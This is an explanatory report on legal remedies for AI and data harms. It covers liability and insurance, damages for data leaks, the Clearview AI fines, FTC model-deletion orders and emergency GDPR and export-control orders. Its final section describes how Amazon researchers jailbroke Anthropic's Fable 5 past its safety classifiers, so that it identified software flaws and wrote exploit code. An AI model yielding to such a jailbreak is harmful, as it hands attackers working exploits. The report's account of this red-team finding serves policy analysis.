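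Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such rules can also exclude people whose activity does more good than harm. A university group that publishes a useful model for free may have no income to pay an insurance premium, even if the model's public benefits far exceed its risks.

Insurers would also struggle to price a type of disaster that has never happened, and their own funds are limited. In Noema, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt its developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy. Once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the company, making it ten times larger doesn't change what the company expects to pay.

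### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes making developers pay for possible catastrophes before they happen. When an AI system causes a harm small enough for its developer to pay for, a court would add punitive damages for the much larger harm that the same conduct might have caused.

Suppose the company in the example also has a 10 per cent chance of causing a near miss that does $2 million of damage. If the disaster happened, the company would leave $900 million unpaid. The disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening, so the expected shortfall is $9 million. To collect that amount on average from near misses, a court would have to add $90 million to the damages for each one. The company could just afford the total of $92 million, and it would now have good reason to spend $5 million on a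 precaution that prevented both events.

If the near miss had only a 1 per cent chance, the court would have to add $900 million, which the company couldn't pay. The scheme therefore works best when small accidents are much more common than large ones and have the same causes. Weil acknowledges that liability may not be enough to deter disasters that are unlikely to produce near misses. If someone stole a model and secretly used it to make a weapon, for example, there might be no near miss first.

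Developers might also prevent the small accidents without making a disaster less likely. For example, a developer could stop its chatbot from giving embarrassing advice but do nothing to protect the model's weights. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil replies that courts should award the most damages when preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. A court would need to understand fairly well how the two are connected, and experts may disagree about that.

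American constitutional law is another obstacle. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would seldom be lawful, and in the example they are 45 times. Courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so legislators would probably have to create a new rule. Even that rule might not survive a constitutional challenge.

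Weil would combine punitive damages with strict liability and with insurance requirements that increase as models become more dangerous, according to Harvard's notice of a talk in February 2026. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil argues against three other scholars, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see lawsuits mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives. The example supports Weil's view for frequent accidents whose damages a developer can afford, and the other three scholars' view for a rare disaster without warning.

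### Why victims of data leaks struggle to recover

Data leaks are much more common than disasters, and large companies can often afford to pay for them. Proving a claim is harder. Suppose a thief copies a woman's driving licence from a car rental firm's records in 2026 and someone uses it to take out a loan in 2029. By then the deadline for suing may have passed, although some American states count the time only from when a victim discovers the harm. If a hotel and a phone company have also leaked the licence, she may be unable to show which copy the fraudster used. A company generally has to pay only for harm it caused, so all three might pay nothing.

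Many victims also lose too little to justify hiring a lawyer. Suppose a leak costs a million people $200 each, or $200 million in total, but only 2 per cent of them can prove their loss and are willing to sue. The company would pay $4 million. Shavell shows that a court could restore deterrence by setting damages at the harm divided by the chance that the company will have to pay for it. Each successful claimant would then receive a windfall of $10,000 ($200 divided by 0.02), but the other 980,000 victims would still receive nothing.

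A class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone affected, can also increase what the company expects to pay. The contractors suing Mercor are trying this. A class action makes small claims worth bringing, but the members still have to show that the leak harmed them, and courts disagree about what counts as harm.

### Whether losing control of data counts as harm

American federal courts hear a claim for damages only if the claimant has suffered a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), 8,185 people sued a credit bureau that had wrongly flagged them as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. The bureau had sent businesses the credit reports of 1,853 of them. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that only those 1,853 could claim damages for the false flags, because the other 6,332 had faced only a risk of harm.

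The Court added that someone facing an imminent and substantial risk might obtain an order to prevent the harm. Such an order helps if a company still controls the data, but not once an anonymous thief has copies.

Lower courts have since let some victims of data theft sue before anyone has used their details for fraud. In 2022, a federal appeals court allowed a claim by a former ExecuPharm employee after a ransomware gang posted her data on the dark web. In 2025, another appeals court allowed claims against the insurer Elephant by people whose driving licence numbers had appeared there, but not by people whose numbers hadn't. A thief who keeps the files private can therefore leave victims without a claim, even though the thief could publish them at any time.

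European courts require less. In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled in a case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency that had put data about more than six million people online (C-340/21). It held that fear of future misuse can itself be harm that deserves compensation, if the fear is genuine and well founded. It also held that the agency had to prove its security had been adequate, which helps victims because they rarely know how an organisation protected its data.

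The risk of misuse must be more than hypothetical. In January 2024, the same court ruled on a case in which a German electronics shop had handed a customer's papers to the wrong person and got them back within about half an hour. It held that the customer couldn't claim damages for fear of misuse if nobody had read the papers. Someone whose data has been copied and sold has a much stronger claim.

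Germany's Federal Court of Justice went further in November 2024, ruling that losing control of personal data is harm in itself, even if nobody has misused the data and the victim isn't afraid. In that case, unknown people had collected data on about 533 million Facebook users, partly by entering huge numbers of possible phone numbers into a tool for finding friends, and published it in 2021. The court suggested that about €100 might be suitable compensation. Paying that amount to all of the roughly six million people affected in Germany would cost Meta about €600 million.

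This approach suits irreversible leaks because victims don't have to wait years for a fraud they may never be able to trace. But someone whose phone number was already public may receive as much as someone whose stalker has found them, unless the second person can prove a larger loss.

The EU court has kept other limits. It ruled in September 2025 that fear and annoyance can count as harm, but that claimants have to prove they have these feelings and suffer from them. It also said that a company's degree of fault must not affect the amount of damages. EU data protection law treats damages purely as compensation, so judges can't increase them to make up for victims who never sue, and deterrence depends largely on fines.

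Illinois avoids having to value the harm by setting fixed sums. Under its Biometric Information Privacy Act, a claimant can win $1,000 from a company that broke the law through carelessness, or $5,000 if the company acted recklessly or on purpose. The state's supreme court has held that claimants don't have to show further injury. Facebook paid $650 million to settle one such case. A later case, against Apple, concerns the face templates that its Photos app creates. Rijo (2026) reports in *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos* that a judge refused to end the case in September 2026, ruling that encryption did not take the cloud copies out of Apple's control.

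In 2024 Illinois legislators reduced the sums at stake by limiting each person to one award for repeated scans by the same company, instead of one for every scan. A federal appeals court has applied the limit to older cases, which experts expect to lower settlements, according to Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026). The limit also makes an employer less likely to go bankrupt because its staff used a fingerprint time clock twice a day for years.

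### The European fines against Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American company, has copied billions of photographs from websites and social media without asking the people in them. Its software computes a template from each face. A customer, usually a police force or another government agency, uploads a photograph of a stranger and receives other pictures of the same person, with links to the pages where they appeared.

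Data protection authorities in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands have fined Clearview roughly €100 million in total. The largest fine was the Dutch one, €30.5 million in September 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that the Dutch authority also banned the use of Clearview's service and warned companies that they could face heavy fines for working with it.

By April 2025 Clearview had paid none of its EU fines, according to *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation by the Greek newsroom Solomon. Clearview appears to have no offices or assets in the EU for authorities to seize, and no treaty requires American courts to collect the fines. Greek officials couldn't deliver their decision, because, as their consulate in New York recorded, nobody from the company had come to receive it. One official told Solomon, "We don't expect to get the payment,"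 and said the purpose was to "name and shame."

Clearview may have enough assets to pay at least some of these fines, but regulators cannot reach them. This weakens deterrence much as bankruptcy does, because fines give a company no financial reason to obey if it expects to pay nothing. Clearview could still lose European customers, and according to Solomon, people in the EU now seem able to reach its service only by disguising their location.

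The Dutch authority has investigated whether Clearview's directors are personally liable. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers, who could face prison if prosecutors took up the case and won. A criminal case might have more effect than another fine, because managers could be arrested if they visited Europe.

Britain has had more success establishing its authority, but it hasn't collected any money either. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022. A lower tribunal ruled that the ICO had no power to impose the fine, because Clearview served foreign police forces and government agencies. The Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). It found that Clearview's work related to monitoring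 the behaviour of people in the UK and that British law applied.

The Upper Tribunal sent the question of whether the fine was justified back to the lower tribunal. In December it allowed Clearview to appeal, and *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (Ashfords, 2026) described the case in March as heading to the Court of Appeal, so the parties were still disputing whether the ICO could impose the fine four years after it did.

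### The American settlement

American courts can reach Clearview's assets, but those assets may be too small to cover the damages. If a million Illinois residents each won $1,000, the company would owe $1 billion. A confidential valuation put its worth at about $225 million in January 2024, and the retired judge who mediated the case said the company couldn't pay even a judgment in the tens of millions. Lawyers for the people in the database said they and the company were "trapped together on a sinking ship", according to Biometric Update's *Clearview settles BIPA lawsuit*.

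The two sides therefore agreed to a settlement that would give the victims the equivalent of a 23 per cent stake in Clearview, worth about $51.75 million at that valuation. The victims would receive money if Clearview was sold or listed on a stock exchange. A court-appointed official could instead sell the stake or demand 17 per cent of the company's revenue since the settlement was approved. Clearview accepted no new limits on its business.

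Two members of the class objected that their compensation would grow if Clearview expanded the practice they had sued to stop. A federal appeals court rejected that as a reason to overturn the settlement. Judge Hamilton (2026) wrote in *In re Clearview AI* that the alternative to an uncertain stake in the company was a serious risk of bankruptcy, which might leave the victims with little or nothing even if they won at trial.

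The court nevertheless cancelled its approval of the settlement on 13 July 2026 because of how the money was to be divided. Illinois residents would have received ten shares each, residents of California, New York or Virginia five, and people elsewhere one. Nobody in the negotiations had represented only that last group. The parties can now negotiate again or go to trial.

Some of the original plaintiffs had been prepared to bankrupt Clearview by continuing the case. Bankruptcy might have stopped the company, but the photographs could have survived. The searchable collection of billions of faces is probably Clearview's most valuable asset, and creditors would have had reason to sell it.

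An earlier lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union affected Clearview's use of its database more directly. In a 2022 settlement, the company accepted a permanent ban on giving most private businesses access and agreed to let Illinois residents opt out. It later extended the opt-out to residents of some other states with new privacy laws. These terms protect people from being identified by a shop or a private investigator, but not by the police.

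Clearview AI's database has kept growing, from 40 billion images in November 2023 to 50 billion the following year, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview facial recognition searches double, database reaches 50B images*. In February 2026, US Customs and Border Protection had a $225,000 contract for access to more than 60 billion images, according to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported ICE contracts with Clearview AI for facial recognition technology*.

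Those totals don't show how many of the images are of Europeans, whose data several authorities had ordered Clearview to delete. Clearview's former chief executive said the company couldn't comply with the French order, because a photograph doesn't reveal a person's citizenship. If that is right, photographs of people in France are probably still in the database, and removing them all may be impossible without deleting many other people's photographs too.

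## Orders to delete data and models

A fine leaves a company with the data it obtained unlawfully, so regulators often order the company to delete the data too. If the company has already trained a model on the data, the model still works after the data is deleted. The company can keep selling the model, and users may be able to extract data it has memorised.

For this reason, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began ordering companies to destroy models built with unlawfully obtained data, as well as the data itself. This is called *model deletion*. Some lawyers call it algorithmic disgorgement, after *disgorgement*, a court order to give up the profits of wrongdoing.

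### The FTC's orders from 2019 onwards

In September 2019 the FTC fined Google for collecting children's data on YouTube without their parents' consent. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) recounts that Commissioner Rohit Chopra objected to the terms. Under those terms, Google kept a prediction algorithm that the children's data had made more valuable.

Two months later the FTC went further with Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Its Facebook app had told users it would not collect identifiable information, but it collected their Facebook IDs and information about their friends, more than 50 million people in all. The FTC ordered the company to delete the data and any algorithms or equations that "originated, in whole or in part, from" it. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (Lee, 2025) notes that the company had already shut down, so the order mattered mainly as a precedent.

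The next order, in 2021, was against a company that was still operating, Everalbum, whose photo storage app grouped pictures by the faces in them. Everalbum switched this feature on by default, gave most users no way to turn it off until April 2019, and used their photos to develop its own face recognition technology. The FTC made the company delete the models it had developed with those photos. Similar orders followed against WW (formerly Weight Watchers) in 2022 and the education company Edmodo in 2023, both over children's data.

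The words "in part" make these orders very broad. A company must delete a model if any of the training data was unlawful, however small the share and whether or not that data improved the model. Wilf-Townsend calls this a "no bad bytes" rule and notes that, read literally, it could require OpenAI to destroy its main models over a single blog post in their training data.

The FTC has sometimes required less than full deletion. Its 2023 order against the camera maker Ring made an exception where deletion was technically infeasible. The same year, it charged Amazon with unlawfully keeping children's voice recordings from its Alexa devices, but let Amazon keep the models it had already trained on them.

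### OkCupid and Clarifai

In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave users' photos to Clarifai, a company that develops face recognition, although OkCupid's privacy policy did not allow this. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief*, OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai, and OkCupid set no conditions on how Clarifai could use the photos. The FTC also alleged that OkCupid and its parent company, Match, tried to obstruct the investigation. Biometric Update's *FTC order bars OkCupid from misleading users about biometric data sharing* reports that the agency went to court to get documents from Match.

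| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2014 | Clarifai's founder asks OkCupid for data, and OkCupid hands over nearly three million photos with demographic and location details |
| 2019 | The New York Times reports on Clarifai's use of the photos, and the FTC opens an investigation |
| May 2022 | The FTC asks a court to make Match produce documents |
| 30 March 2026 | The FTC announces a settlement with OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas, without a fine |
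| 7 April 2026 | Clarifai certifies to the FTC that it has deleted the data |
| 16 April 2026 | Clarifai tells the office of Representative Lori Trahan that it has deleted any models trained on the data |

The settlement, the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), bars OkCupid and Match Group Americas for 20 years from misrepresenting how they handle personal data, but it does not require anyone to delete anything. The FTC had no power to fine them for this type of violation. It did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing, and Clarifai was not a party to the settlement.

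Clarifai's statement about the models was less formal than its statement about the photos. It certified to the FTC in a document that it had deleted the data, but the public learned that the models had been deleted from Trahan's office, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). Clarifai did not answer Reuters' questions about how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them.

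Clarifai had the photos for more than eleven years, so most of the harm deletion could have prevented had probably already happened. Face recognition has improved greatly since 2014, and Clarifai may have stopped selling its earliest models long before it deleted them. Deleting the models can't undo any identifications customers made with them or take back whatever Clarifai earned from them.

Deleting the photos still does some good, though much less than it would have done in 2015. Thieves can no longer steal them from Clarifai, as they stole licence scans from IDScan, and Clarifai can't train any more models on them.

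The photos may also have influenced models that Clarifai kept. Developers sometimes use one model to help produce training data for the next, so the photos could have improved a newer model's accuracy even if that model never processed them. Clarifai said it had not shared the data with third parties, but The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* notes that it isn't known whether other companies have licensed or derived models.

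### What a deletion order needs to work

A deletion order fully succeeds only if four conditions hold. First, the regulator knows who holds the data or model and has power over that holder. Second, the holder has records of which data went into which model. Third, no one else has a copy. Fourth, someone can check that the holder obeyed.

| What the regulator wants deleted | Is the holder known? | Are there records of the training data? | Is this the only copy? | Can anyone check? |
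|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own hosted model | Yes | If the company kept them | Usually | Partly |
| Stolen data | Not if the thief is anonymous | Not for any model the thief trains | No | No |
| A model derived from an unlawful one | Sometimes | Often incomplete | Often not | Rarely |
| Published weights | The developer is, but few of the downloaders are | If the developer kept them | No | Only for the developer's own copies |

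When data is stolen, a regulator has nobody it can order to delete the stolen copies. It can still make the company that suffered the theft delete what remains on its servers, which at least prevents a second theft of the same files.

Orders to delete derived models are weak mainly because records of the training data are often incomplete. Developers often train on collections that other people assembled, and Wilf-Townsend notes that tracing the origin of every item may be infeasible. A business that adapts someone else's model may know even less about the data used to train it.

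The FTC has tried to get data deleted even after a company has shared it. A settlement that took effect in 2024 required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to instruct anyone who had received certain customer photos from it to delete the photos and any models derived from them. Lee says it is unclear what would happen if a recipient refused, because the recipients had not agreed to the settlement.

If a developer has already published a model's weights, an order to delete the model would not bind the people who have downloaded them. In Wilf-Townsend's view, deletion would then do little for the victim, but a developer that escaped deletion because it had published the model would benefit from having made the harm worse.

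An inspector can't rule out other copies, even when a company says it had the only one. Regulators therefore rely on sworn statements, backed by the threat of prosecution for perjury, and on powers to question staff and examine records. The OkCupid settlement gives the FTC such powers over OkCupid and Match Group Americas, but not over Clarifai, which had the photos. Neither Clarifai nor the FTC appears to have published technical evidence of the deletion.

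### Wilf-Townsend's test for proportionality

Wilf-Townsend accepts that the FTC's early orders were plausibly proportionate, because Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum seem to have built specialised models largely from unlawful data. But Wilf-Townsend objects to applying the same rule to large general-purpose models.

An order to delete a whole model can be disproportionate when only a small part of its training data was used unlawfully. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, at a cost of $78 million by one estimate. Shakespeare's complete works come to about 1.2 million tokens, or 0.000009 per cent of the total. If every token mattered equally, their share of the training cost would be about $7. Good writing may improve a model more than an average web page does, but hardly enough to justify deleting the whole model if using Shakespeare's works had been unlawful. Ordinary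 disgorgement would take only the profit that came from the wrongdoing.

The threat of deletion could also distort lawsuits. Someone with a claim worth $100 could demand millions from a developer that might otherwise lose its main product. Private claimants have begun to ask for deletion. In 2023 the New York Times asked a court to order the destruction of OpenAI models that incorporate the newspaper's articles.

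Deleting a model also cannot be reversed at a reasonable cost, because a developer that later wins an appeal would have to pay for a new training run unless the court had let it keep a locked copy.

Wilf-Townsend suggests that a court should first estimate roughly how much of a model's value comes from the unlawful data. If most of it does, deletion is probably appropriate. If not, the court should consider whether the company knew it was breaking the law, and weigh the harm of deleting the model against the harm of keeping it, including effects on the public such as the loss of a model with medical uses. The court should also consider whether a milder remedy would be enough, such as an output filter or a fee for each infringing output.

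Courts already take a similar approach to buildings that cross a neighbour's boundary. The court usually lets the building stand and makes the builder pay for the land if the overlap is small, the builder made an honest mistake and demolition would be expensive.

The first step of the test may be the hardest. Margot Kaminski, who reviewed Wilf-Townsend's and Lee's articles for Jotwell, warns that arguments about a model's value could undo a central benefit of model deletion, which is that nobody has to put a price on the harm. A rough estimate should be enough at the extremes, such as one novel in GPT-4's training data or a face recognition model trained entirely on one app's photos. Estimating will be much harder when a company has further trained a general model on a small amount of unlawful data that made it commercially useful.

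### Lee's argument that deletion often misses the harm

Lee argues that people use one name for two different remedies. In the first, regulators may order a model deleted because the company obtained the training data unlawfully, which takes away what the company gained. In the second, which is closer to recalling a dangerous car, they may order a model deleted because its use is hurting people, even if the developer built it lawfully.

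The Rite Aid case shows how a deletion order can fail to address the harm. Rite Aid used face recognition from outside suppliers to compare shoppers with pictures of people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. The system produced many false matches, and one led an employee to search a child. The FTC objected to how carelessly Rite Aid had used the system, not to how it had collected the pictures. But it ordered the deletion of models derived from the pictures, which may not have included the suppliers' models that produced the false matches. The FTC also banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for five years, which addressed the harm more directly.

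Deletion can also hurt people who did nothing wrong. Many businesses build on the same large model, so deleting it might shut down a translation service or a medical tool without affecting the broker that sold the unlawful data. According to Kaminski's review in Jotwell, Lee accepts that deletion may be justified if the offence is egregious or the possible harm is great, but thinks it often will not be. Product regulators have milder options, such as warning labels and repairs, and Lee wants a similar range for AI. This criticism is weaker for a small model that only one company uses.

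### How well deletion deters

Supporters of model deletion see its severity as an advantage. Rebecca Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, wrote that it should send companies a clear message that collecting data illegally to train AI is "not worth it." A company usually collects data to build something, so once it has a finished model, losing the data may do it little harm. Model deletion also spares officials from working out how large a fine would deter a very profitable company.

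The FTC had another reason to favour deletion. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that an important provision of the FTC's governing law did not allow the agency to recover wrongful profits. Kaminski suggests that commissioners may have been trying to replace the powers they had lost. Wilf-Townsend thinks model deletion is still available as a remedy after the ruling, because it prevents future use of a model rather than taking past profits.

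An order to delete a model deters less the later it comes. Suppose a model earns $10 million a year for five years, until a better one replaces it. An order after one year costs the company $40 million, but an order after five years costs it nothing. To deter a company that expects a slow investigation, a regulator would need to take the past earnings as well, through a fine or some other payment.

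By 2026 the FTC had become more cautious about ordering deletion. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, reported that Commissioner Mark Meador said people regard deleting data and algorithms as "more extreme measures". He was speaking on the day the FTC announced the OkCupid settlement, and added that all options were still available but that a remedy had to solve the problem. The FTC had also settled with Disney for $10 million over children's data without requiring deletion. The latest model deletion orders that Wilf-Townsend lists, against the data companies Mobilewalla and Gravy Analytics, date from January 2025.

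The government can still obtain large payments when a statute authorizes them. In August 2026 TikTok agreed to pay $400 million to settle claims that it had illegally collected data from children under 13, according to Law360's *TikTok Inks $400M Deal With DOJ To End Kids' Privacy Suit*. The children's privacy law used in that case does not protect adults, such as the people whose photos OkCupid gave to Clarifai.

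## Emergency orders to stop processing or withdraw a model

Clarifai had OkCupid's photos for more than eleven years before it deleted them. An emergency order can stop a company much sooner, while officials or judges are still deciding the case, but some of these orders will be mistakes.

### The American test for a preliminary injunction

The current American test for a preliminary injunction comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008). Environmental groups wanted to restrict the Navy's use of sonar in training off California because they believed it could deafen or injure whales and dolphins. The Court held that plaintiffs must show that they are likely to win the case, that they are likely to suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, that the balance of hardships favours them, and that an injunction is in the public interest.

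The lower courts had required only a "possibility" of irreparable harm because the groups had a strong case. The U.S. Supreme Court called that standard "too lenient". It also held that the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed the harm to the animals, even if that harm was irreparable.

The test is hard to meet when a disaster is unlikely but would be very large. Suppose publishing a model's weights has a 5 per cent chance of causing $1 billion of irreparable harm, and a delay would cost $10 million. The expected harm is $50 million, five times the cost of waiting. A judge who applied the test strictly would still refuse an injunction, because a 5 per cent chance isn't "likely". Justice Ginsburg, who dissented, preferred a sliding scale that would let plaintiffs with a very strong legal claim show a lower likelihood of harm. Her approach wouldn't help if no law prohibited the release.

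The Court noted that the Navy had used sonar in those waters for 40 years, so this was not a new activity with unknown effects. A plaintiff might argue that a new kind of AI model deserves more caution, although the Court did not say what standard would apply to a new activity. The Court also said that the Navy did not have to wait until it could not train enough sailors before asking a judge to lift the restrictions, because by then it might be too late. A start-up that an injunction would bankrupt could make a similar argument.

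Officials who act under their own statutory powers don't have to pass this test, but a company that asks a court to suspend their order usually does.

### Emergency powers under the GDPR

Under Article 58 of the GDPR, a data protection authority can warn a company that its plans are likely to break the law, temporarily or permanently ban it from processing data, and order it to erase data. The authority doesn't have to show irreparable harm, but its measures must be proportionate.

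When a company operates across the European Union, the data protection authority in the country of its main EU office normally leads the case. For many technology companies that country is Ireland. Article 66 of the EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) allows other authorities to bypass this arrangement in exceptional circumstances, if they see an urgent need to protect people's rights. Their measures take effect immediately, but only in their own country and for no more than three months. An authority that wants final measures can ask the European Data Protection Board for an urgent decision, which the Board must adopt within two weeks.

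The Board has not always agreed that a case is urgent. In May 2021, Hamburg's authority provisionally banned Facebook from using German WhatsApp users' data for its own purposes, as JD Supra describes. The Board declined to order final measures that July because it found too little evidence of an infringement or urgency. But in 2023, it extended a temporary Norwegian ban on Meta's behavioural advertising to the whole European Economic Area.

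*Regulation (EU) 2025/2518* (2025) will change the procedure on 2 April 2027. An authority will have to ask for the Board's decision at least four weeks before its own measure expires, which leaves about nine weeks to prepare the request. If another authority has warned that action is needed and the lead authority still misses an extended deadline for its draft decision, the matter will be presumed urgent, which will make it easier for the other authority to act.

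### What emergency orders have stopped

The cases below include a refused injunction and an ordinary German order that followed an emergency ban in Spain. World, formerly Worldcoin, scans people's irises to prove they are human and gives them cryptocurrency in return.

| Case | Start of the conduct | Date of the order | What the order stopped | Was training or collection already complete? | Outcome |
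|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy and ChatGPT | Public launch in November 2022 | 30 March 2023 | Processing of data about people in Italy | Training of the existing models was | Service returned after four weeks; a court annulled a later fine |
| Kenya and World | Public launch in July 2023 | 2 August 2023 | New scans | For about 350,000 people | A court ordered deletion in May 2025 |
| Spain and World | By July 2023 | 6 March 2024 | New scans and use of existing ones | For about 400,000 people | World agreed to extend its pause |
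| Germany and World | By July 2023 | December 2024 | Keeping some iris data | Yes, for the data concerned | World appealed |
| Ireland and X's Grok | 7 May 2024 | X agreed to stop on 8 August 2024 | Training on EU users' public posts | Partly, after three months | X made its promise permanent in September 2024 |
| Brazil and Meta | New privacy policy on 26 June 2024 | 2 July 2024 | Training on Brazilians' data under the policy | Probably not | The regulator lifted the ban on 30 August 2024 |
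| Germany and Meta | Planned for 27 May 2025 | Court refused on 23 May 2025 | Nothing | No | Training went ahead |

Italy's authority acted ten days after a data breach at ChatGPT, but by then OpenAI had trained the models behind the service. OpenAI blocked access from Italy, which did not remove any data from the models. The ban gave the authority bargaining power, though. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April after publishing more information about how it used data and giving Europeans a way to object to the use of their data for training.

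The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the Italian authority's later fine of €15 million on 18 March 2026. The authority had opened formal proceedings in January 2024, three weeks before Ireland's authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's European base. The court held that the Italian authority should then have transferred the case to Ireland. It did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law (ADVANT Nctm, *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order*, 2026).

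The Irish authority went to court in August 2024, after X had spent three months collecting public posts to train its chatbot Grok. X promised to keep those posts out of later training, but the privacy group noyb complained that nobody had explained what would happen to data already in X's systems.

Brazil's regulator imposed its ban on Meta six days after the company's new privacy policy took effect, and threatened a fine of 50,000 reais (roughly $9,000) a day. Meta then suspended its generative AI features for users in Brazil. The regulator lifted the ban after Meta promised clearer notices and an easier way to opt out.

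In the Cologne case, the court could have stopped the training before it began. Meta had announced its plans in April 2025, which gave a German consumer organisation time to apply for an injunction. The judges provisionally found that Meta had a legitimate interest in training on public posts and that measures such as an opt-out limited the intrusion. If a court later disagrees, the model will already have been trained on the posts. In August 2025 another German court rejected an application by a Dutch foundation, SOMI, because SOMI had waited too long to claim urgency.

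A late order is more useful against iris scanning than against model training. World scans people one at a time, so a ban still protects everyone who hasn't been scanned. When World's developer asked a Spanish court to suspend Spain's ban, the court refused within days, partly because the company's possible losses were mainly financial.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners, who used it to find and repair software flaws. Fable 5 was for the public and relied partly on *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. According to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and officials had not objected.

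| Date and Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 June, evening | Amazon tells officials that its researchers have bypassed the safeguards |
| 12 June, 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the models, by the company source's account |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives an export control directive from the Commerce Department |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Users lose access |
| 26 June | The government lets selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
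| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

The directive required a licence before Anthropic could give any foreign national access, including those in the United States and those on its own staff. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone less than five hours after the letter arrived. It could not have done this if the models' weights had been published.

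### The dispute over the reason

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials were worried about a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model to get round its safeguards. Amazon's researchers had used one to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

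On the day of the order, Anthropic objected that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them. It later tested eight other models, including its much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and reported that all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration. If so, the shutdown did little to hinder attackers, who could have used another model. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this conclusion. But Katie Moussouris, the head of a security company, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed out of proportion.

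A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, later told Congress that the order rested on an evaluation of the model's risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order beforehand and said the rules did not require them to.

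Officials had some reason to worry, because a minor jailbreak can be an early sign of a more serious one, and they couldn't rule that out overnight. But restricting access by nationality was a poor way to deal with the threat, because an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak. Americans lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell them from foreigners.

*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that some observers suspected the administration wanted to punish Anthropic. The company was already challenging the Pentagon in court over a separate decision to label it a supply chain risk. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) suggested that the department could end the speculation by explaining the threat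 publicly.

### Whether the order was legal

The Commerce Department relied on both a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology and a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the use of these grounds against every foreign person unprecedented. It adds that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export.

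The central legal question is whether letting someone use a model counts as releasing its technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers it a considerable stretch to say that it does, because a user who sends a prompt never sees the weights. The department could reply that access lets foreign developers copy some of a model's abilities through distillation. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) found the government's legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

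No court decided whether the order was lawful. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn it. The company dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. An emergency order can easily end before a judge rules on it, leaving officials free to use the same disputed power again.

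### What the shutdown cost

Legion said the order disrupted its product and operations every day, according to Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic's Fable*. Other businesses that had connected their software to Fable 5 had to find a replacement. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised them to check their contracts, data rules and validation procedures before switching.

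The order did limited damage because Anthropic's older models stayed available and Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few businesses could have come to depend on it. The same order against a model that hospitals had used for a year would have done much more damage.

The order also took Mythos 5 away from people using it to repair software. Two weeks later, the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use it again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Flaws they would have found in the meantime went unfixed for longer.

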